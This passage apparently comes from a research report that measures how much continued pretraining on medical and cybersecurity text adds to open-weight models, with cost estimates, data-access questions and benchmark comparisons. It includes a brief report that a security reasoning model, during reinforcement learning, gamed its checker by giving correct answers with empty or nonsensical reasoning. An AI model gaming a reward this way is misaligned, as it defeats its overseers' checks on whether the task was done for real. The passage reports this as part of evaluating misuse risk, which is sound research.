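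F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Doll and colleagues report that their classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.80 (F1 0.87), so it missed one medical page in five. The classifier that selected chemistry papers for ChemPile scored 0.77 against expert labels, so that part of the collection is likely to contain more papers from other subjects, or to miss more chemistry, than the other classifiers' scores would imply.

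These scores overstate how well a classifier will work when relevant pages are rare. For example, if 5 in every 1,000 web pages concern security, a million pages include 5,000 security pages. A classifier that accepts 90% of those and 1% of the others would keep 4,500 security pages and 9,950 irrelevant ones, so less than a third of the result would be about security. If it accepted only 0.1% of the others, the share would rise to 82%. The two classifiers would look almost equally good on a test set that is half security pages.

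The size of a corpus therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Yu and colleagues sampled 50 pages from each of several score ranges and had a stronger model judge their relevance. Fewer than half of the sampled pages were relevant at scores below 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they set the threshold there and accepted that a sizeable minority of the pages they kept would be off-topic. A threshold of 0.9 would have left 0.23 billion tokens after removing duplicates, about a tenth of what they kept. RedSage's team, using a different classifier and a later version of FineWeb, found six times as many candidate tokens before removing duplicates. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what each team counted as security.

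### What is closed

Some specialist text is not freely available for training. Publishers charge for access to many scientific papers, and the free abstracts on PubMed seldom include the details of the method. A university subscription may let staff read a paper but not train a model on it. Companies also keep some corpora private. The RedSage paper reports that Cisco published its model without the training text, and that Google has not disclosed how much text it used to train its security model, SecGemini.

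Yu and colleagues release Primus under the Open Data Commons Attribution licence (ODC-By), which lets anyone copy and reuse a database if they credit its source. The licence covers the database as a compilation, and the people who wrote the individual pages may still hold copyright in them. Copyright restrains legitimate developers more than dangerous ones, because a hospital or university employs lawyers and has a reputation to protect, while someone planning an attack has little reason to care about this uncertainty.

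Some expert knowledge has never been written down, so licensing more text cannot supply it. Alampara and colleagues describe "hidden variables" in chemistry, conditions that affect an experiment but that nobody controls or reports. One example is seasonal changes in laboratory air, which chemists mention only in private, if at all. Mayoral-Vilches makes a similar argument about security, citing earlier work on automated penetration testing which concluded that models are limited more by a lack of records of how experts work, including their failed steps, than by a lack of basic ability. His company gathers and supplies such records, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but it fits the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw when they trained gpt-oss on hacking exercises.

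### What the training costs

The computing cost of a training run follows from three numbers: the parameters in the model, the tokens in the corpus, and the speed of the hardware. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. For a model with P parameters and T tokens, the total is about

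6 × P × T

Training a model with eight billion parameters on Cisco's 5.1 billion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.1 × 10⁹), or about 2.4 × 10²⁰, operations. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip developers use for training, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. At that speed the run takes about 170 GPU-hours, so eight GPUs would finish in less than a day. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 8.75 times as many operations, or about 1,500 GPU-hours.

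Continued pretraining costs little because most of the training is already done. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so one pass through Cisco's corpus adds about 1/3,000 to that total.

RedSage reports the GPU-hours its training used, which allows a check on the formula. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the 11.7 billion tokens took about 3,200 GPU-hours, while the formula with the assumed speed predicts 390. The training ran on A100 chips, whose peak speed is about a third of an H100's, and reached about 16% of the A100's peak. Part of the shortfall comes from a memory-saving setting that repeats some calculations, which the formula does not count. Communication between 32 chips in eight machines would also have slowed the training.

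| Run | Operations | GPU-hours at the assumed speed | GPU-hours at the speed RedSage's team achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 5.1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 170 | 1,400 |
| 70 billion parameters, 5.1 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 1,500 | 12,200 |
| 70 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 1.7 × 10²² | 11,700 | 96,000 |

If a rented GPU costs $2 an hour, the first run costs between about $340 and $2,800. The last run, which trains a large model on a corpus the size of Meditron's, costs between about $23,000 and $190,000. Even the highest figure is well within the seven-figure budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for a capable attacker.

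### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers one successful pass through a finished corpus. Doll and colleagues made two passes, which doubles the cost, and had to lengthen the opening phase of training because their runs were unstable. Other teams also have to pay for failed runs and for trials to find good settings. RedSage's team used a further 576 GPU-hours on fine-tuning and on training the model to prefer better answers. Testing and staff add to the cost.

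Preparing the data can take more compute than training on it. Doll and colleagues needed about 400 GPU-hours to run their classifier over the German web pages. The English FineWeb that RedSage's team searched is about 55 times as large, so the same classifier would need some 22,000 GPU-hours, several times what that team used for training. Smaller classifiers need less compute, and Yu and colleagues used a very small one. People who know the field are also needed to choose sources, write crawlers and check samples by hand.

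Publishing a filtered corpus removes most of this cost for everyone else. Anyone can now train on Primus for about the price of the training run, without crawling or sorting text. Cisco published its model but not the training text. Other people can use what the model learned, but anyone who wants to give the same knowledge to a newer or larger base model has to gather the text again.

Cost still limits how much text careful teams train on. RedSage's developers divided their corpus into 20 parts and stopped training after five to control the cost. At their training speed, all 46.8 billion tokens would have taken about 12,800 GPU-hours, or about $26,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. That is a serious expense for a university group but not for a large company or a government.

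### Adaptation by groups linked to states

In the best-known public case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research body, the Academy of Military Science, had adapted the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a model intended for military dialogue and question answering. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce them once the weights were public.

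ChatBIT's reported training data consisted of about 100,000 military dialogue records. At 500 tokens each, that would be 50 million tokens, or one percent of Cisco's corpus. ChatBIT is a case of fine-tuning as this report uses the term, so it is good evidence that researchers linked to a military will build on open weights, but weak evidence about continued pretraining, which would have needed far more text. The public record may also be a poor guide to what states do. The costs above would not stop a government from training a model on its own classified reports, and it would have no reason to publish a paper about doing so.

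### Restricting the data

Since computing is cheap, some people look to control access to the text instead. Alias Robotics provides the CAI Dataset only to partner organisations and selected customers, partly for privacy, because 1,059 of the sessions contain passwords, access keys or similar secrets that users pasted in. Mayoral-Vilches also argues that restricting access makes casual misuse harder.

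He defends gathering the records by arguing that security workers were already producing them and that collecting them in one place does not change what is possible. This is hard to square with his case for the dataset. If a shortage of expert records holds security models back, then gathering records from 16,768 internet addresses into one collection removes the shortage for whoever obtains it. The records were of little use to a developer while they were scattered.

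Biosecurity researchers have proposed similar tiers of access for the most sensitive biological data, with most data left open. Such controls would work best on unreleased results. They can do little about papers already in PubMed Central and in developers' copies of it, and these papers are the usual raw material for continued pretraining in biology. For published text, the remaining option is for developers of open-weight models to leave documents out of their own training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Someone who later wants to put those documents back must find them and pay for a training run, which may be inexpensive, judging by the figures above.

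## Biomedical models compared with their base models

Medicine is a good field for measuring what continued pretraining adds, because many medical models and their base models are public and anyone can give both the same questions. The developers of early medical models reported clear gains. Later comparisons found that most of these gains disappear when testers prompt both models with equal care, although a small gain in knowledge appears after fine-tuning.

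### Meditron and BioMistral

Chen and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL released Meditron in November 2023. They continued pretraining the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model, on papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines. They reported that, across four medical question sets, Meditron scored six points higher than the best public model of similar size and ten points higher than the strongest model they had fine-tuned from Llama 2.

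In a smaller training run, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) built *BioMistral* by training Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model from Mistral AI, on about three billion tokens of open-access articles from PubMed Central. After fine-tuning both models, they reported an average accuracy of 57.3% for BioMistral on ten medical tests, against 55.9% for its base. BioMistral scored higher on seven of the tests and lower on three.

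Both teams compared their model with its base, but Jeong and colleagues note that neither fully accounted for the effect of the prompt. Some of Meditron's comparisons also mixed methods. On one question set, the developers compared a fine-tuned Meditron with Clinical Camel, another medical model built on Llama 2, which had only been prompted.

### Ten medical models and their bases

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with their bases and found little improvement. They acknowledged that they had not tested the common claim that medical pretraining gives a better starting point for fine-tuning. The 2025 revision added that test, three more models, and eight question sets based on patients' clinical notes.

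Only four of the ten models clearly went through continued pretraining as this report uses the term: the two Meditron models, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM, all trained on PubMed articles. The three Med42 models trained mainly on exam questions and instructions. Clinical Camel trained on chatbot conversations, 20,000 PubMed articles and some exam questions. The developers of the two OpenBioLLM models have not disclosed their training text.

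For each model and question set, the researchers tested 110 prompts, combining eleven formats with ten sets of worked examples, and kept the one that scored highest on separate validation questions. But if a medical model's developers had published a suitable format, they used that and searched only over the examples. They therefore tested only ten prompts for BioMistral and 110 for its base model, which makes BioMistral's results slightly more impressive.

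They then ran their bootstrap test with 10,000 redraws of the questions. They counted a win for the medical model if the 95% interval for the gap lay entirely above zero, a loss if entirely below, and otherwise a tie. They did not correct for the number of comparisons. Two equally good models would produce a false win in about one comparison in forty.

The medical knowledge tests are thirteen question sets, including licensing exams, questions about research abstracts and nine subjects from MMLU. The Med42 models had trained on most of these questions, so the researchers left those models out, leaving the seven models from 2024. In the 89 remaining comparisons, the medical models won 9.0%, tied 56.2% and lost 34.8% with no worked examples in the prompt. With three examples, they won 12.4%, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. BioMistral was the only model that won more often than it lost in both settings,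 although its absolute scores were fairly low. Meditron-7B lost 76.9% of its comparisons with three examples.

### Knowledge or answer format

Many of these losses are weak evidence about medical knowledge. In the main test, a model writes its answer freely, and a program checks whether the text matches the correct option. An answer that repeats the list of options or names two of them counts as wrong. The researchers therefore ran a second version, called constrained decoding, which limits the model to the answer letters and takes the most probable one. The table converts the published percentages for three worked examples into numbers of question sets. Its last column gives the results after fine-tuning, which cover fewer question sets.

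| Medical model | Base model | Free answers: wins, ties, losses | Answer letters only: wins, ties, losses | After fine-tuning: wins, ties, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0, 9, 4 | 2, 9, 2 | 3, 1, 0 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0, 3, 10 | 1, 12, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 6, 7, 0 | 1, 12, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0, 1, 12 | 1, 9, 3 | 3, 1, 0 |
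| Clinical Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 0, 7, 4 | 1, 8, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4, 9, 0 | 3, 7, 3 | 2, 2, 0 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 1, 8, 4 | 1, 9, 3 | 1, 3, 0 |
| Total | | 11, 44, 34 | 10, 66, 13 | 14, 12, 0 |

Restricting the models to answer letters removed all ten of Meditron-7B's losses to its base model, so Meditron-7B had probably become worse at giving a clear answer rather than worse at medicine. The restriction also cut BioMistral's wins with worked examples from six to one, so much of that advantage seems to come from answering in the right form more often than its base did. Without worked examples, BioMistral won four comparisons either way, so it probably gained some knowledge.

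Meditron-70B improved most without worked examples. With free answers it won none of the thirteen comparisons and lost five, but with answer letters only it won four and lost three. In that setting, the four models with clear continued pretraining won 12 comparisons, tied 36 and lost 4, while the other three won 3, tied 25 and lost 9. This suggests that training on a large body of medical text adds a little knowledge that a free-answer test can miss. The evidence is weak because the models were grouped after the fact and there are only seven of them.

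The choice of prompt affected the results more than medical training did. Without worked examples, the medical models' share of wins rose from 9.0% to 74.2% when the researchers gave each medical model and its base a prompt chosen to suit the medical model and dropped the statistical test. For Clinical Camel, changing the prompt alone reversed the result. With three examples, it won none of its comparisons and lost 36.4% when each model had its own prompt, but won 54.5% and lost none when both used the prompt that suited Clinical Camel. On one question set, the prompts that suited the two models differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

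### The gain after fine-tuning

Jeong and colleagues tested whether medical pretraining gives a better starting point by fine-tuning both models in each pair on the training questions from each set. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. For each model and question set, they tried fifteen combinations of settings and kept the best. This is the comparison of D with B in the four-arm design, and it removes most differences in answer format because both models learn the same format.

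After fine-tuning, the medical models beat their base models in 14 of 26 comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, with an average gain of 1.6 points. BioMedGPT-LM changed the most. It had lost twelve of its thirteen three-example comparisons before fine-tuning, but afterwards it beat its base on three of four question sets. It appears to have learned something from the PubMed articles that it could not use until fine-tuning taught it how to answer.

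Models with clear continued pretraining won 11 of 16 comparisons, against 3 of 10 for the others. The models with continued pretraining also have older bases, which may account for part of the difference. But Clinical Camel has the same base as Meditron-70B and tied both of its comparisons, which suggests that the training text is the cause.

On the full biology part of WMDP, a gain of 1.6 points would fall below even the 2.1-point detection threshold calculated earlier for closely related models. It is also much smaller than the ten-point advantage that Meditron's developers reported over a fine-tuned Llama 2. Some of that difference may come from the use of LoRA, which often works less well than training all the weights, and Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results. A larger reason may be that they tuned the base model as carefully as the medical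 one.

The gain did not extend to clinical notes. These tests involve, for example, determining whether a doctor's note shows that a patient has diabetes, or what an abbreviation means in context. After fine-tuning, the medical models tied with their bases in 90.7% of comparisons, won 6.7% and lost 2.7%. Before fine-tuning, two models adapted from Llama 2 70B had won most of their comparisons, probably because they had learned how to respond to a request. Both had trained on conversations, while their base had received no instruction training. Two medical models that also process images showed no consistent gain before or after fine-tuning.

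Clinical notes are closer than exams to the work a medical assistant would do, so this result bears on whether gains in written knowledge carry over to practical tasks. It is limited evidence about hazardous tasks, because reading a note requires comprehension more than rare facts, and every test in the study offered a fixed set of answers. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that medical training might help with open-ended work, such as advising patients or recommending treatment.

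### Virology and genetics

The MMLU subjects closest to hazardous biology are virology, with 166 test questions, and medical genetics, with 100. Jeong and colleagues chart the results for both, but their study provides little evidence about either subject because the tests are so small. If two unrelated models scored near 60%, their scores would have to differ by 10.5 points on virology or 13.6 on genetics for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level. If a medical model and its base disagreed on 15% of the questions, the thresholds would be 5.9 and 7.6 points.

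The prompt search was also unreliable on these subjects because it used only 18 validation questions for virology and 11 for genetics. A model can get only twelve different scores on eleven questions, so many of the 110 combinations must have tied, and chance probably decided which prompt the researchers used.

The medical models did show a gain in the fine-tuning test, but that test left out all the MMLU subjects because each has only five training examples. BioMistral's developers did report genetics scores after fine-tuning, 64% for BioMistral and 57% for its base. That gap is seven questions, just below the threshold for closely related models. The gain might be real, but the test is too short to tell.

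### German medical text

Doll and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS used their corpus of German medical web pages to adapt three chat models, two with about 7 billion parameters and one with 24 billion. They tested the models on German versions of three MMLU medical subjects and a set of licensing-exam questions.

Their most useful contribution is a control that the studies of English models lack. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text. Only 0.89% of those documents were medical, so the comparison shows how much of a gain comes from medical content and how much from extra training on German text.

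Training on web pages weakens a chat model's ability to follow instructions, so Doll and colleagues merged each adapted model with the original. They used a method called spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which treats a block of weights from each model as an arrow and finds an arrow between them:

merged = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] × original + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] × adapted

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and t sets how far to move from the original model (t = 0) toward the adapted one (t = 1). The value of t varied from layer to layer.

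| Base model and training text | As released | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, medical text | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical text | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random German text | 59.1% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B, medical text | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The two smaller models gained several times the 1.6 points that English medical models gained after fine-tuning, but not all of this came from the medical text. Training on random German text produced about 45% of Qwen2.5 7B's gain before merging and over 60% after. Medical text raised the average by 3.2 points more than random text did before merging, and by 2.3 points more after. The standard error on each average is about 1.6 points, so neither difference would be clearly larger than chance if the scores were independent. The model trained on random text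 scored slightly higher on the licensing questions, which Doll and colleagues say needs further investigation.

The study used merging in place of fine-tuning, so it has no fine-tuned copy of each base model. Without one, it doesn't show whether the medical text also helps someone who was going to fine-tune anyway, and these gains are not directly comparable with the 1.6-point figure.

The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two written answers. It chose the adapted Qwen2.5 7B over the original in 66% of comparisons. The adapted model also won 31% of its comparisons with the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model, up from 9% for the original Qwen2.5. However, the adapted 24-billion-parameter model lost to its own base, even though its exam scores had risen by three points. Doll and colleagues suspect that the merging method works less well for large models. After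 adaptation and merging, Mistral 7B also mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12, a problem that Qwen2.5 7B did not show.

### How quickly the gain arrives

The same group then tracked how knowledge grows during training (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*). They adapted eight Qwen chat models, from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and saved 18 checkpoints of each. They merged every checkpoint with the original model, gave each merged model medical exam questions, and had GPT-5 mini compare its written answers with the original's.

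To measure speed, they fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, and found the point where a model reached 90% of its total gain. A simple curve of this kind is:

G(t) = G_max × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

In this formula, t is the number of training tokens, G_max is the total gain, and τ determines how quickly the model approaches that gain. The model reaches half of the gain after about 0.7τ tokens and 90% after about 2.3τ.

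Exam accuracy reached the 90% point after a median of 3.5 billion tokens, and judged answer quality reached it after 1.7 billion. Only six of the eight accuracy curves levelled off clearly enough to use. In five of those six, judged quality levelled off first, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Doll and colleagues treat it as a tendency and do not claim an exact ratio.

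Much of the early rise in quality seems to come from style. The judge's scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while its scores for factual accuracy kept rising and closely followed the exam results. The change in which tokens the model tends to produce, which was measured without the judge, also levelled off early, after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. On a test with scoring rules written by doctors, only two of the eight models ended above their starting point, the two with the clearest exam gains.

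An adapted model may sound like a specialist before it has gained much specialist knowledge, so people who judge its hazard by reading its answers may overestimate what it knows. They may also miss knowledge the model gains later if they stop measuring when the answers stop improving.

The figures also suggest that most of the available gain comes from a fairly small amount of text. On the curve above, a model that achieves 90% of the gain after 3.5 billion tokens achieves half of it after about one billion. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on 3.5 billion tokens would take between 100 and 850 GPU-hours by the earlier estimates. Specialist models trained on ten times as much text may gain little from most of it if the additional text is similar. The results might differ for a collection of papers on many subjects, because each paper could contain facts that the others lack.

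### Why a well-trained base may gain less

The loss function partly explains why some base models gain less. If a model gives the true next token a probability p, training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is nine times as strong when p is 0.1 as when p is 0.9. A base model that already predicts a medical paper well therefore changes little when it trains on the paper again.

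Jeong and colleagues note that the public collections commonly used for pretraining often include PubMed, so general models have probably already been trained on much of this text. The amount of earlier training also matters. Meditron's corpus equals about 2% of the two trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2, but less than 0.3% of the fifteen trillion used for Llama 3.

The results fit this explanation. After fine-tuning, the Llama 3 models in the study by Jeong and colleagues beat their base models in three of eight comparisons, while Meditron and BioMedGPT-LM, built on Llama 2, did so in nine of twelve. This evidence is limited because nobody outside the project knows what text the Llama 3 models, both called OpenBioLLM, were trained on. The gains are also larger in German than in English, as expected if the base models' training data included less medical text in German.

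A high starting score also limits the gain. In the German study, Mistral 7B gained 6.7 points after merging and the 24-billion-parameter model gained 3.0, but the larger model had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The gains reduced their errors by 13% and 11%, respectively. Larger models do not always benefit less from specialisation. Doll and colleagues cite work by Malaquias Junior and colleagues on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text, which tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. Contrary to that team's expectation, the advantage of specialisation per unit of computing grew with model size.

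Merging, which BioMistral's developers also used, may reduce the gain in chat models. It takes almost no computing time, but a merged model's weights may lie only partway towards the specialist's, which limits how far the model can change.

Some developers train from scratch instead of starting from a finished base model. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes a series of medical models that the Chinese company Baichuan trained this way on 20 trillion tokens. The company contrasts its approach with continuing the pretraining of an existing model, and says its training methods balance general ability with medical expertise. By the earlier formula, training a 14-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours, a hundred times as many as the largest run in the cost table. Few groups could afford this, and those that could would no longer be adapting an open-weight model.

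These explanations imply that English medical models may be a poor guide to models like gpt-oss, whose developers filtered out hazardous biology text. Such a model would probably predict the missing text badly, so training it on that text later would change its weights more.

### General models overtake specialists

Jeong and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B, a general model, outranked the older medical models Meditron-70B and BioMistral on the public leaderboard. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, only five months after Meditron and about two months after BioMistral.

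The German tests show a similar pattern. BioMistral averaged 43.6%, or 48.2% after merging, while an unadapted later version of Mistral 7B scored 49.7%. Doll and colleagues think this is mainly because BioMistral trained mostly on English text, so the result is weak evidence of its medical knowledge in English. Comparing Mistral with Qwen is more informative. Specialist training raised Mistral 7B to 56.5%, but Qwen2.5 7B scored 59.1% without any. The 24-billion-parameter model scored 71.9% without specialist training, compared with 65.3% for the adapted Qwen2.5.

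Someone who wanted the most medical knowledge from an open-weight model would therefore do better to start with a newer or larger base. Specialist training can still add to that base, and the adapted 24-billion-parameter model has the highest score in the German study. It leads the unadapted version by three points, a gap that could easily be due to chance if the two scores are treated as independent.

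## Cybersecurity models compared with their base models

Specialist training has had roughly the same effect on security models as on medical ones. It adds one to four points on average over a set of tests, which is less than a user gains by picking a larger or newer base model. Most of the gain comes from matching software flaws to their types in an official list of weaknesses. Attackers have little use for this task.

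### Foundation-Sec-8B

Kassianik and colleagues released Foundation-Sec-8B, an adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated documents about attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures in the training text to give them more weight. This makes the model useful for studying whether continued pretraining raises hazardous knowledge, because descriptions of how attackers work are among the security material closest to offence.

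They compared the model with its base on four tests and ran each test ten times. Two of the tests come from a collection called CTIBench. One has 2,500 multiple-choice questions on threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. In the other, weakness mapping, the model identifies the type of weakness behind each of 1,000 software flaws from its public description. The remaining two, CyberMetric and SecBench, are general multiple-choice security exams. The team also tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and WhiteRabbitNeo, the uncensored security model.

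| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | WhiteRabbitNeo 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions | 62.3% | 62.9% | 66.2% | 67.8% |
| Weakness mapping | 63.0% | 63.1% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| CyberMetric | 84.8% | 84.6% | 84.8% | 91.8% |
| SecBench | 73.5% | 73.8% | 72.3% | 83.2% |
| Average | 70.9% | 71.1% | 73.8% | 78.4% |

Two of the four differences between Foundation-Sec and its base are larger than chance would explain. The model gained 3.9 points on the threat-intelligence questions, where the threshold is about 2.7 if the scores are independent, and 9.0 on weakness mapping, where it is about 4.1. The loss on SecBench is about seven questions out of 600 and could easily be noise. The gains came with the 2.4-point fall in general knowledge on MMLU reported earlier.

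The team reports the improvements as percentages of the base model's score, so the nine-point rise in weakness mapping appears as 14.29%. Comparing it with the medical results requires the figure in points.

Specialisation added 2.9 points on average, and moving to the 70-billion-parameter Llama added 7.5. The larger model beat the base model on all four tests, while the specialist beat it on two. Anyone with enough hardware can download the larger model and get that gain without training anything. The specialist matched the larger model only on weakness mapping, where it scored about a point higher, a gap within chance. On that task, training on five billion tokens of security text helped about as much as making the model almost nine times bigger.

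RedSage later tested the same two models with its own software and prompts. It found a gain of 9.6 points on weakness mapping, very close to Cisco's figure, but only 1.3 points on the threat-intelligence questions. The average over nine security tests rose from 75.4% to 76.9%. The average gain on the eight tests other than weakness mapping was 0.4 points.

### Primus and RedSage

Yu and colleagues at Trend Micro built Primus from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the same base. Continued pretraining raised its average accuracy on six tests by 3.1 points, nearly the same gain as Foundation-Sec's. Weakness mapping again improved most, from 59.1% to 67.8%. Yu and colleagues also report a 15.88% rise in an aggregate score, from 2.29 to 2.66. This is hard to interpret because the score adds up the six accuracies and subtracts the average error on a seventh test, which involves predicting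 how severe a flaw is. About half of the rise came from that test, where the average error fell from 1.27 to 1.09. Mayoral-Vilches's survey of security models repeats the 15.88% as a gain in percentage points, which overstates it several times over.

RedSage started from the pretraining-only version of Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its developers made three versions, each trained further on different text. Training on 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web pages raised the average score on nine security tests from 80.8% to 82.7%. Training only on hand-picked documents, less than a tenth of that size in total, raised it to 84.5%. Training on both raised it to 84.6%.

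The hand-picked documents include the standard public catalogues of attack techniques and weakness types, which probably explains their advantage. The weakness-mapping score rose from 63.5% to 67.6% after training on the web pages and to 78.6% after training on the hand-picked documents. The version trained on both also gained 12 points on KCV, the known-vulnerabilities test in SECURE, a benchmark on industrial control systems. These two tests account for four fifths of its total gain, and its average gain on the other seven was one point.

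General ability fell less than it did in Cisco's training. The version trained only on web pages, which included replay text, lost 0.1 points on MMLU, and the version trained on both corpora lost 0.9. The smaller loss may be due to the replay text, the base model or a gentler training schedule, because the two teams' work differed in all three.

Several teams have tested these models. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) introduced a chat version of Foundation-Sec in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* and tested it and Primus against Meta's chat model. The table gives each specialist model's gain, in percentage points, over its base model or the base model's official chat version.

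| Specialist | Compared with | Tested by | Weakness mapping | Average of the other security tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Kassianik and colleagues | +9.0 | +0.9 (3 tests) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | *RedSage* | +9.6 | +0.4 (8 tests) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Weerawardhena and colleagues | +13.4 | −1.3 (5 tests) |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | *RedSage* | +11.1 | +6.4 (8 tests) |
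| Primus | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Weerawardhena and colleagues | +8.1 | −0.9 (5 tests) |
| Primus | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | *RedSage* | +10.2 | +2.3 (8 tests) |
| RedSage | Qwen3 8B | *RedSage* | +14.9 | +2.4 (8 tests) |

Scores on weakness mapping rose by 8 to 15 points in every row, whoever ran the test. Taken together, scores on the other tests changed by about a point in either direction in four rows and by more than two points in three, and those three rows all come from RedSage's team.

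Much of that disagreement seems to come from answer format. On SecEval, a multiple-choice security exam, Weerawardhena and colleagues scored Meta's chat model at 85.5%. RedSage's team scored the same model at 35.4% on a test of the same name. Foundation-Sec's chat version trailed Meta's model by two points in one team's test and led it by thirty in the other's. Because both teams tested the same Meta model, the difference probably comes from how each team selected the questions and extracted the answers. The medical comparisons had the same problem, which is the main reason to put little weight on any single average in the table.

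A newer base model, by contrast, gave a clear improvement. In RedSage's tests, the unadapted Qwen3 8B averaged 80.8%, while Foundation-Sec-8B, a model of the same size, averaged 76.9%. Foundation-Sec scored higher only on KCV and on weakness mapping, where it led by 12 points.

### The chat and reasoning versions

Weerawardhena and colleagues made Foundation-Sec's chat version by fine-tuning the adapted model on instructions and examples of preferred answers. They avoided teaching it new security facts at this stage because earlier work suggests that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to make things up. So its security knowledge had to come mainly from continued pretraining.

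Cisco's fine-tuned model beat Meta's chat model on only two of the six security tests. It scored 13.4 points higher on weakness mapping and 2.7 points higher on the threat-intelligence questions, but between 1.3 and 3.8 points lower on the other four. It also scored lower on MMLU, with 60.2% against 67.9% for Meta's model. Cisco and Meta fine-tuned on different data, so these differences reflect both the security text and the fine-tuning.

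RedSage's chat version has the same limitation, though it did better. It averaged 81.3% on the nine security tests, compared with 75.7% for Alibaba's chat version of Qwen3 8B and 82.3% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Specialisation nearly made up for a fourfold difference in size. But RedSage's developers had also fine-tuned it on 266,000 security conversations, which must account for some of the 5.6-point lead.

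In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a third Foundation-Sec model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained it on about two million examples, over a quarter of them about security, and then used reinforcement learning in which a program checked the final answer. It scored 75.3% on weakness mapping, the highest score of any model they compared, and 69.1% on the threat-intelligence questions, about the same as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (69.2%).

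During reinforcement learning, the model at first learned to give correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, because the checker evaluated only the answer and shorter responses lowered the training loss. This suggests that the model could recall or guess the answers to some training tasks without reasoning. The team then added a penalty for missing or trivial reasoning.

The report by Yang and colleagues puts the pretraining corpus at 8 billion tokens, while the first report put it at 5.1 billion. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores, but it makes any estimate of the gain per token uncertain by more than half.

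Mayoral-Vilches also cites work on a larger model by Salahuddin and colleagues, who adapted Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with a corpus of only 126 million words and reached 71.8% on the threat-intelligence questions. If Yang's figure of 69.2% for the unadapted model is comparable, the gain was 2.6 points, about the smallest difference that 2,500 questions can distinguish from chance. The two teams may have prompted the model differently, so the true gain could be smaller or larger.

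### Training for offence without the pretraining

WhiteRabbitNeo, an adaptation of Llama 3.1, is the model in this group that comes closest to being built for attackers, but its developers tuned it without continued pretraining on a comparable body of text. On every test Cisco ran, the small version scored within 0.6 points of its base model, and the 70-billion-parameter version within 0.4. These differences are all smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

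This kind of tuning probably adds little knowledge, which would support the view that a model acquires facts mainly in pretraining. But the four tests measure general security knowledge, and WhiteRabbitNeo's developers wanted a model that would help with attacks without refusing. Tuning can make a model much more willing to assist an attacker without improving its scores on these tests.

Results for its successor, DeepHat, are harder to interpret. The small version is built on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a coding model, and its developers say they trained it on over a million security questions and answers. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that it scored 9.2 points higher than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on weakness mapping and 5.1 points lower on SecBench. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is related to DeepHat but is not its base model, so the comparison shows only that question-and-answer training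 might also teach weakness mapping.

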